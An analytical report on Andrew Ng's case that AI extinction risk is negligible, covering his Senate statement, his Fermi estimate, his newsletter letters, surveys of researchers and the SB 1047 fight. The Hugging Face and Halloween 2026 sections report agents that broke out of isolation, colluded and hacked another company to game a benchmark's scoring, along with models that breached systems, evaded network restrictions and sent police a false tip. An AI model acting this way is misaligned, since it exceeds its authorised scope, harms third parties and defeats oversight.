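# Andrew Ng's influence on industry and policy debate over AI risk

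## Who Andrew Ng is and why Ng thinks AI extinction is implausible

Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who started the Google Brain research project, co-founded the online course company Coursera and has taught machine learning to millions of people. Since 2023 he has been a prominent opponent of the view that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Ng holds that the danger is negligible, that much of the alarm serves the people who raise it, and that laws aimed at it would do more harm than good. Some researchers at companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have publicly disagreed.

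"Existential risk" covers human extinction and any equally permanent catastrophe, such as a lasting loss of human control over the future. "Extinction risk" is narrower, though people often treat the two terms as the same. Ng usually disputes extinction risk.

### Career and financial interests

Ng joined the Stanford faculty in 2002, later directed its AI laboratory and still teaches there as an adjunct professor. He led Google Brain in 2011 and 2012, co-founded Coursera in 2012 and has chaired it since 2014. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. According to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), he has since run DeepLearning.AI, which provides AI training; LandingAI, which makes software that interprets images; AI Fund, which helps entrepreneurs build AI companies; and AI Aspire, an advisory firm. He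 has been on Amazon's board since April 2024. Every board nominee won a majority at the May 2026 shareholder meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*.

These positions give Ng a stake in the argument over AI risk. DeepLearning.AI and Coursera do better when more people decide to learn AI, and AI Fund's startups do better when the law puts few burdens on companies that build with it. His interest through Amazon is less straightforward, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, a frontier developer whose staff have issued some of the warnings that Ng dismisses. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic since 2023 and then agreed to add up to $25 billion, most of it conditional on performance. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded pre-tax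 gains of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings, more than half of its pre-tax income for the quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Ng is therefore criticising a company whose success enriches the shareholders he represents, which a purely financial account of his motives would not predict. He also argued his position to the Senate four months before he joined Amazon's board.

### Technology and applications

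Ng made that case in December 2023 in written evidence to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of sessions at which senators heard from people who build, study and criticise AI. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* describes AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with so many uses that no single verdict on its safety makes sense. Ng counts a model as technology, "essentially a piece of math", while a company is only experimenting with it in a data centre and it has no outside users. It becomes an application once engineers turn it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. He wants governments to regulate applications and calls regulating the technology "ill-advised".

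Ng compares AI to Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. The motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application, and a regulator can list the hazards of a blender but not those of motors in general. Ng uses the comparison to argue against compute thresholds, which trigger legal requirements based on how much computation went into training a model. A White House executive order had just adopted one, and California legislators would try another in the 2024 bill SB 1047. Ng likens this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender, yet either could drive a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He argues that small models, like large ones, can give bad medical advice or control a weapon.

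Ng grants that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, which weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Someone can favour a compute threshold without believing that size is harmful in itself, as long as they believe that computation gives a usable early sign of what a model will be able to do, before anyone has measured it. Motors are also a poor match for models because an engineer knows what a motor does before fitting it into a product, whereas developers find out what a large model can do by testing it.

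Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that one recital of the EU's AI Act covers both the harms that Ng wants governments to put first, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and the loss of control that he regards as fiction.

Ng does support some regulation. He wants medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe, and lending software not to discriminate. He thinks obligations should grow with a product's danger and reach, much as workplace safety law places more requirements on large employers, because a chatbot with 100 million users carries more risk than a research project with 100, and the company behind it can more easily handle the paperwork. He would also widen a proposed social media bill to cover any company that delivers content to a large audience, so that the largest platforms would have to give information to government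 agencies, academics and journalists. He cites YouTube, where for years even employees were not broadly aware that the recommendation system was amplifying hateful content.

Ng also wants Congress to give bodies such as NIST, the federal standards institute, and the Department of Energy enough money to hire expensive AI engineers, and to require them to write out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate the chance of each. He thinks fears of catastrophe are "vastly overhyped", but this work could show the government that he is wrong.

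### Who gains from fear

Ng accepts that some people who warn of catastrophe are sincere, but he says in his statement that three groups benefit from alarm. Large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software can use fear to obtain licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. (Ng often uses "open source" for AI models that others call open-weight, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.) Non-profits can raise funds to fight "phantoms" they created. Individuals gain visibility, which brings them speaking fees.

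Ng accuses large companies of a form of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving established firms. This can happen, since a compliance cost that a large company barely notices can keep a small rival out of the market. But Ng names no company that did this and gives no evidence of anyone's intentions. Even a proven motive would not settle whether the warnings are true, because a firm can profit from a correct warning, just as Ng's own businesses can profit from correct reassurance.

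Ng has nonetheless kept making this charge. In October 2026, introducing The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), his newsletter's issue on AI fears, he wrote that fear-mongering had long been a tactic for winning publicity or influencing investors and politicians. He had made the same complaint to Bloomberg a month earlier, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 100 million views. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Coxon's post describes executives and senior researchers who tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. That is the reverse of hype. Coxon's post is one person's testimony, but Constantin also found imitation rather than coordination in the wave of posts that followed.

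Ng believes alarm about AI extinction is already doing damage, whatever the motives behind it. He believes it keeps some students out of AI because they don't want to contribute to human extinction. Lawmakers have limited time to spend on AI, and he fears they will spend it on remote catastrophes instead of risky products already in use. He gives no figures for either effect.

### The one-in-ten-million estimate

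In the statement's best-known passage, Ng works through a Fermi estimate of the probability that an AI system "takes over" and causes human extinction within the next 100 years. To make this kind of rough estimate, a person splits an event into steps and multiplies together a guessed probability for each step.

For AI to cause human extinction, one of the world's top AI systems must go rogue and adopt, deliberately or by accident, a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng imagines someone asking a system to reduce carbon emissions and the system deciding that the best way is to remove the humans. He puts the chance of a system going rogue in this way below 0.1%, because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Other leading AI systems must then fail to identify the rogue system and raise the alarm or stop it. Ng thinks this is unlikely, with a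 chance below 1%, because companies, academia and society are getting better at spotting AI risks. The rogue system must also acquire the means to kill everyone, perhaps by gaining access to nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. Ng puts the chance of this below 1% too, because killing every human probably requires making the Earth uninhabitable, and safeguards protect the tools that could do it.

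Multiplying 0.1% by 1% by 1% gives 0.00001%, or a 1 in 10 million chance per century. At that rate, an AI-caused extinction would happen once every billion years on average.

Ng calls the calculation hypothetical, meant to illustrate the process "rather than give a definitive answer", and admits that some of its assumptions are debatable, such as that the system responsible would be one of the top ones. He says more rigorous study would produce a better number, but he believes the risk of this scenario is "vanishingly small" regardless. Constantin repeats the figure as the odds of AI causing human extinction, but Ng offers it for a single scenario.

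That restriction is serious because the total risk includes every route to disaster. Ng's chain leaves out a group of systems acting together, a system outside the leading ones, and people who deliberately use AI to kill. It also leaves out permanent catastrophes with survivors, which count as existential risk but not as extinction risk. Even if 1 in 10 million were exactly right for the scenario, the total risk would be at least that high.

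Elsewhere in the statement, Ng discusses deliberate misuse. On bioweapons, he argues that the laboratory work is the obstacle, just as winning an Olympic medal remains very hard even though ChatGPT can tell anyone how to do it. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to agree. He also expects an early warning, because drug companies should be producing cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist can produce a pathogen. On cyberattacks, he thinks that making software flaws easier to find favours defenders, who can patch them, except where a strong attacker such as a state meets a weak target such as a regional bank. These are sensible reasons to expect a low probability, but Ng does not estimate how low.

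The multiplication has a problem of its own. It gives the right answer only if each figure already takes the earlier events as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here A is a leading system going rogue, B is other systems failing to stop it, and C is its acquiring the means to kill everyone. Ng's reasons for giving B and C such low probabilities assume ordinary conditions, in which AI systems are closely monitored and weapons are well guarded. Once a leading system has turned on humanity, conditions are no longer ordinary, and B and C may therefore be likelier. Rival systems trained by similar methods may share the fault, and a system able to evade all monitoring may also be able to get past the security around weapons. The table shows how the product of the three probabilities changes if B and C are likelier for these reasons, and then if A is likelier too.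 The alternative figures are illustrations, not anyone's forecast.

| What has to happen | Ng's figures | Linked failures | Higher guesses throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading systems fail to expose or stop it | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| All of these together | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |

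Assuming that failures are linked is enough alone to raise the estimate 500-fold. Using higher guesses throughout raises it to 0.5%, which is 50,000 times Ng's result, and no measurement rules those guesses out. A Fermi estimate is useful because it makes people write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them, but the result is only as good as the guesses. Ng's figure of a billion years also assumes that the risk stays the same every century, which is hard to believe for a technology that changes this fast.

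### The reply to the critics, and a rival number

Ng's best answer is that people who warn of extinction rarely specify the steps that would lead to it. Most of their arguments, Ng writes, amount to "it could happen". Nobody can prove that AI will not kill everyone, just as nobody can prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead hostile aliens here. He also borrows the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman's point that people asked about a tsunami picture one and so overestimate its likelihood. Ng suspects that AI scientists make the same mistake about AI, in which case averaging their opinions would not remove the error.

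The most prominent recent estimate on the other side is open to this complaint. Evan Hubinger leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Responding to Coxon in September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The missing plan is a reason for worry, but it doesn't give critics a chain of steps to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, has given odds of 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but his figure is for catastrophe, a looser term than extinction.

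Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times Ng's, even though it covers a tenth of the time. A gap that large can arise without either of them talking nonsense, because a hundredfold disagreement about each step in a chain of three multiplies out to a million. Reaching 10% requires an average probability of a little under 50% per step, while Ng's average is a little under 0.5%.

Ng is right to ask the people who warn of extinction to show their reasoning. But he has more to prove than his reply suggests. He cannot be expected to be certain that AI will not wipe out humanity, since it is impossible to prove a negative, but the sentence or two he offers in support of each step is too little to justify being 99.99999% sure.

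### The Hugging Face intrusion

Events in July 2026 tested some of those reasons. OpenAI was running AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, through a hacking benchmark. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents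 hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Ng's low estimate of the chance that a system goes rogue relies on the assumption that advanced AI knows people want it to behave. These agents knew this and attacked anyway, though wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to wipe out humanity. The incident is stronger evidence against his confidence that other systems would raise the alarm, since most of the agents that could have objected joined the attack. However, those agents all belonged to one company, and monitors that OpenAI had not switched on for these tests would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance, as The Batch noted. The intrusion has no bearing on whether an AI system could acquire the means to kill everyone.

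The Hugging Face incident is a stronger objection to Ng's distinction between technology and application. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that drove most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. It had no customers, so by Ng's definition it was still technology, and a rule that gets stricter as a product reaches more people would have put it in the lowest tier. It still broke into another company's servers. The Batch concluded that the remedy is better engineering and safety practice, "especially for models still in testing", rather than a pause in development. That may well be right, but Ng's 2023 proposals would not have required such practice for a model that was not yet a product.

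## What Ng tells practitioners and what they believe

Ng has also put the case he made to senators to a much larger audience of practitioners, the people who build software with AI. His online courses had attracted about 8 million learners by 2023, and he writes a regular letter in his newsletter, The Batch. Neither fact shows how many people he has persuaded, because learners can enrol in a machine learning course without reading his views on extinction, and practitioners who read his letters may disagree with him.

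### The letters

Ng set out the argument for these readers in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his Halloween letter in The Batch in October 2023. He had sought out people who feared that AI could cause human extinction and asked them how it could happen. Some thought a malicious person might use AI to create a bioweapon. Others thought an AI system might wipe out humanity inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species without realising it. Ng found these answers too vague to assess. But the second answer does not fit the chain of events behind his one-in-ten-million estimate. That chain starts with a system whose goal involves getting rid of humans. People who drive a species to extinction usually want something else, such as farmland.

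In the same letter, Ng supports his claim that talk of extinction keeps students out of AI by citing high school students who said it made them apprehensive about the field. They were taking courses designed by Kira Learning. Ng does not say how many students said this or whether any of them changed their plans, and the story comes from a company in which his own AI Fund has a stake. Students also have other worries about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of students fear they will struggle to find work in a world with AI. If fewer students did choose AI careers, it would be hard to know which fear was responsible.

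A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng discussed why people who know a lot about AI give such warnings. Some of the reasons he gives are commercial. An entrepreneur can impress investors by suggesting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and a company can present its own AI as the safe alternative to its competitors' products. Ng has also watched people give mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks they then keep going because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

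This is a plausible account of how opinions harden, but it could also apply to Ng. He has received years of attention for one position, and Constantin observed in September 2026 that Ng's wording had barely changed in three years. Ng's letter is mostly about motives, but he ends it by admitting that they are hard to guess and sensibly says he would rather argue about what a policy would do.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published in March 2026, Ng wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He was now more concerned about an "anti-AI coalition" that surveyed the public to find messages that turn people against AI. He expected a flood of messages about warfare and the environment, and noted that job losses and harm to children also move people to act. He accepted that all four subjects were serious but objected to one-sided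 treatment of them. He drew a comparison with nuclear power, writing that oil companies spent years making people afraid of it and that this led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution caused by other energy sources.

Readers of The Batch do hear about AI going wrong. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, the *Halloween 2026* issue described several other incidents. It reported that OpenAI agents working on timed web-research tasks had left about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, sharing answers and ways around the company's network restrictions. During security tests, Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations, Google's Gemini models guessed or found passwords to get into three companies' systems, and a Meta model changed a real website's database. Another Claude model, assigned to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the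 Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The issue favours better engineering over a pause, and there is a good case for this. Hugging Face analysed 17,600 actions that the agents took in its systems and traced most of them to faulty test setups and monitoring, and the precautions it suggests, such as isolated test environments and short-lived credentials, already exist. But the models came from four of the best-resourced companies in the field. If all four had models go out of bounds within a few months, people may not use good precautions just because they exist, and someone who wants a pause can cite the same incidents.

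Ng was blunter in his September 2026 Bloomberg TV interview, calling the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and again accusing the industry of stoking fear. Constantin, who saw imitation rather than the campaign Ng described, reported that within days tech workers were parodying Coxon's resignation post by replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones.

In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described organised efforts to promote extinction warnings. Groups worried about AI escaping human control were recruiting content creators, some of whom normally made videos about romance novels or tech tips, to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Ng, however, was accusing the industry rather than groups like these.

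### Did Ng's community beat the extinction message?

Ng also wrote in his March letter that "doomsayers" had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "our community beat it back". As evidence that the argument had failed, he cited a large study by a UK group, which he had learned about from a blog called AI Panic. He did not name the group, but it was probably Social Change Lab, which researches social movements and whose March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults closely matches his description.

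*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the main results of a randomised trial in which researchers measured people's willingness to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

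An American test in October 2025 produced a similar result. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk did worst overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk came fourth out of six, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by calling it the weakest theme in every demographic group.

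These tests support part of what Ng says. Extinction was the weakest message in both, and the researchers were looking for messages that would move the public. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's director budgeted $52,750 for such experiments and for publicising their results. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously but recommend talking about jobs and children, because they think public pressure on those subjects will lead to rules that reduce AI risk in general. Ng could fairly object that this means campaigning on one danger to win protection against another.

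However, the tests don't show that Ng's community defeated the extinction message. Both compared messages at a single time among the general public, and the published results don't indicate whether participants had heard a rebuttal. The tests also measured what moves people to act, which can differ from what they believe. Someone may think extinction is quite possible and still prefer to sign a petition about a local data centre, because that petition might succeed. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment with more than 10,000 people in which warnings of future catastrophe did raise concern, though present harms worried people more. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response without reference to opponents. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate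 to a danger that nobody has experienced.

A fall in public concern over the same years would be better evidence for Ng. The LessWrong essay cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, in which the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, write with colleagues that polls show this concern holding steady at around 60%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither links the trend to anything practitioners said.

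Six months after Ng declared the extinction message beaten, it had reached a mass audience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. One story worked with men and women on both sides. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face intrusion and ended with future catastrophes. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Views of a post, like course enrolments, are a poor measure of what people believe.

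### What people in the field believe

The newest survey of people who work on AI suggests that many are gloomier than Ng. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, among whom they count academics as well as industry professionals. Of the practitioners, 46% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 51% expected it to have one in future, compared with 83% and 77% of the public.

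The sample is small, and Loakman and Lin recruited it through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. At most 33 of the practitioners worked in industry. The questions were about AI's effect on society, so practitioners who worry about artists' incomes are counted as negative along with any who worry about human extinction. Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners with a negative view may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. If so, fear of AI could draw some students into the field while putting others off.

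Specialists in AI risk are even more alarmed. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports a survey of 272 of them, conducted in three anonymous rounds by researchers there and at MIT FutureTech. The experts judged that, without action to reduce the danger, 18 of 24 kinds of risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. One extremely costly cyberattack could qualify, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. People who specialise in AI risk are also more likely than other researchers to have been worried before they entered the field.

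*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which gives Ng's position the most support. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse and 9% misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype, and 4% named alignment and control. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were in balance.

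This supports Ng's view that present harms should come first. It doesn't mean that 97% of researchers dismiss extinction, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Most respondents agreed with Ng that advanced models should be open source, but two-thirds also thought that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects. That principle could easily extend to the general-purpose models that Ng thinks the law should not regulate.

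In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AIs with very different final aims would probably all seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The experts who worried least also knew least about such ideas. Unfamiliarity may partly explain their lack of concern, but people who think the danger is remote also have little reason to read about it.

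The group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The 1,321 who answered one version of its question gave a median probability of 5% that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is 500,000 times Ng's estimate, though it covers more outcomes and has no time limit. It may also be too high. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other sceptics did the same, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole.

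In July 2026, more than 1,100 people inside AI companies went further than answering surveys and signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. They chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of AI company employees. Someone can also want the option of slowing down without expecting extinction. The signatories work closer to the development of frontier models than most people who take a course from Ng, and the application builders he mainly addresses barely feature in any of this evidence.

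### Why the surveys cannot measure Ng's influence

None of these surveys reports whether respondents had taken a course from Ng or read his letters. The closest evidence is a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues. It looked at whether scientists' views of AI were linked to their politics, their deference to scientific authority and the news they consume, but a measure of general news consumption cannot isolate the effect of one newsletter. The study found 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public.

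O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Ng's influence on industry could be one reason. They may equally think well of AI because they work with it every day or because their salaries depend on it.

Even a survey with a question about The Batch would be affected by self-selection. People subscribe to a newsletter about AI because the subject already interests them, and many of them probably like the technology. If subscribers turned out to be less worried about extinction than other engineers, Ng's letters might have reassured them, or they might never have been worried. Events about AI risk, by contrast, attract people who are already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or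 severe disempowerment at about 50% on average before the event began. The average among the researchers in the 2023 survey was 16%, and the speakers cannot have caused that difference.

Testing whether Ng changes minds would require giving his letters to a random half of a group of practitioners and then comparing the two halves' views. A weaker test would be to survey people before they subscribe and again a year later, but in a year like 2026 many other things would also affect their opinions of AI.

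## The fight over California's SB 1047

In April 2023, Ng and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held an online discussion to argue against a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than a thousand technology leaders and researchers had called for the pause in an open letter a few weeks earlier. That October, both men signed a Mozilla statement defending open AI models. In 2024, both opposed California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Ng campaigned against the bill and it failed, so it is the obvious case to examine for signs of his political influence.

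### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. After Wiener amended it in August, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the new version 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

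The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that trained a small model or cheaply adapted a large one had no duties as a developer.

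Before training a model, companies covered by the bill had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how they would test for dangerous abilities. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Because the safety plan came before training, a large enough prototype would have needed one even if its developer never meant to release it, as with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

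Under the bill, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

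Open-weight models posed a problem because a company that releases one cannot control what other people do with it. The final text required a developer to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not other copies. The developer's safety plan still had to address the risk that other people would modify the model, including by removing its safeguards.

The August amendments changed much of what opponents had complained about. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary more sympathetic to the bill than to its critics, explains most of the changes in the table.

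| Subject | Before the August amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Penalties for poor safety practice | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or theft, or when a threat to public safety is imminent |
| Lying in safety documents | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| State oversight | A Frontier Model Division with a five-person board | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models with a narrower role |
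| Fine-tuning someone else's model | A computation threshold that the division could change | A minimum cost of $10 million as well |
| Shutdown capability | Arguably every copy of the original model | Only copies that the developer controls |

Brookings considers the change to penalties the most significant and says it greatly weakened the bill's protection. Anthropic had asked for it.

### Ng's objections and the replies

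Ng told the Financial Times in June 2024 that the bill "creates massive liabilities for science-fiction risks", a remark that also appears in *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024). He attacked it in several letters in The Batch and in an X post that more than a million people viewed, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. He also had a call with Senator Wiener, and told Goldman that Wiener "didn't say much" and that later changes to the bill had not addressed his concerns. His other known contact in the state government was a senior lawyer who told him the bill was hard to understand. None of the main accounts of the fight mentions a meeting between Ng and Newsom.

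After the Senate vote in May, Ng wrote a letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, objecting that the bill could make developers liable when somebody else used their model to do enormous damage. He compared this to blaming a motor manufacturer for a guided bomb that uses its motor. He made the same case in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), published in TIME the day after the Assembly vote, and argued that developers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their technology.

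By the time Ng wrote about SB 1047 in TIME, the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that their models were safe, which no developer can do. Brookings points out that even the previous standard, reasonable assurance, came with a statement that it did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

Ng had made a better version of this argument earlier in the summer, in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, an issue of The Batch. He described a team that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely thinks are reasonable, only for a prosecutor to persuade a jury a few years later that they weren't. Brookings replies that AI developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, which has centuries of precedent, so they could face such a jury even without SB 1047. But precedents about cars and machinery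 offer little guidance on which precautions suit a frontier model, so the uncertainty Ng described was real. The bill partly addressed it by listing what a court should consider, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those for similarly powerful models.

The same letter warned that developers who misjudged their model's dangers could go to jail for perjury. At that point the bill did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But a perjury conviction in California requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been enough. Ng seems to have understood this, since he suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they did not intend to lie. In TIME he gave the amendments credit for removing the perjury provision.

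Ng also objected that the unelected Frontier Model Division could charge developers fees and lower the fine-tuning threshold until small teams needed auditors. This was a fair reading of the bill in early summer. In the final version, officials could still change the computation thresholds, but the $10 million and $100 million minimums were fixed in the bill itself. Ng welcomed the minimums in TIME, though he still thought the bill would do harm.

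Ng's argument about open source is stronger. Many startups build on open-weight models that only a much larger company can afford to train, and he argued that the threat of a lawsuit would discourage those companies from sharing them. Brookings accepts part of this. People could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous one was unreasonable. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor critical of the bill, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain "a significant burden" for companies that release open code. But he also described the bill as applying to all AI projects, when it covered only models above certain cost thresholds.

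Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the bill's most prominent supporters, discussed open models in an opinion article that Wiener's office helped to place. *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) is a reply to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, but much of it applies to Ng as well. Bengio supports open source but doesn't think it is always good. Nobody can recall a model after its release, and people were already using one open model to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. He therefore wanted developers to deal with the risks of much more capable models before releasing them. This doesn't refute Ng's point, because startups would lose the use of any model that the law led Meta to withhold, even if Meta was right to withhold it.

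Most of the harms listed in the bill involved people using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, so "science-fiction risks" was a poor description of it. Ng had discussed both bioweapons and cyberattacks in his Senate statement. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation lobbied for the bill, told KQED that people could support it without finding a murderous rogue AI plausible. The clause on AI acting with little human oversight was the closest to what Ng meant by the phrase.

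Ng's underlying complaint was that SB 1047 regulated a technology instead of its applications. This was accurate, and Wiener had chosen that approach. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, asked how a law on applications would work if Meta released a model and al-Qaeda fine-tuned it for terrorism. Al-Qaeda would not comply with Californian regulations, so a rule meant to prevent this would have to apply to Meta. Ng's distinction works much better for medical devices and lending software, whose makers want to obey the law.

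Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill" that required companies to do the testing they had already promised. Ng told Goldman that he would rather see laws against problems such as non-consensual deepfake pornography, and Wiener answered that other bills dealt with those. In July Wiener wrongly insisted that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to both Brookings and KQED, the bill did not rule out suits over negligence before any harm until it was amended in August.

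### The coalition

Ng, LeCun and Li gave the opposition scientific standing. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, a post in the newsletter From the New World by a campaigner against the bill, cited Ng and Li as evidence that mainstream academics opposed it. Ng also urged readers of The Batch to speak out. LeCun's employer, Meta, had a direct interest because it trained expensive models and released their weights. Li argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" and particularly harm university research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

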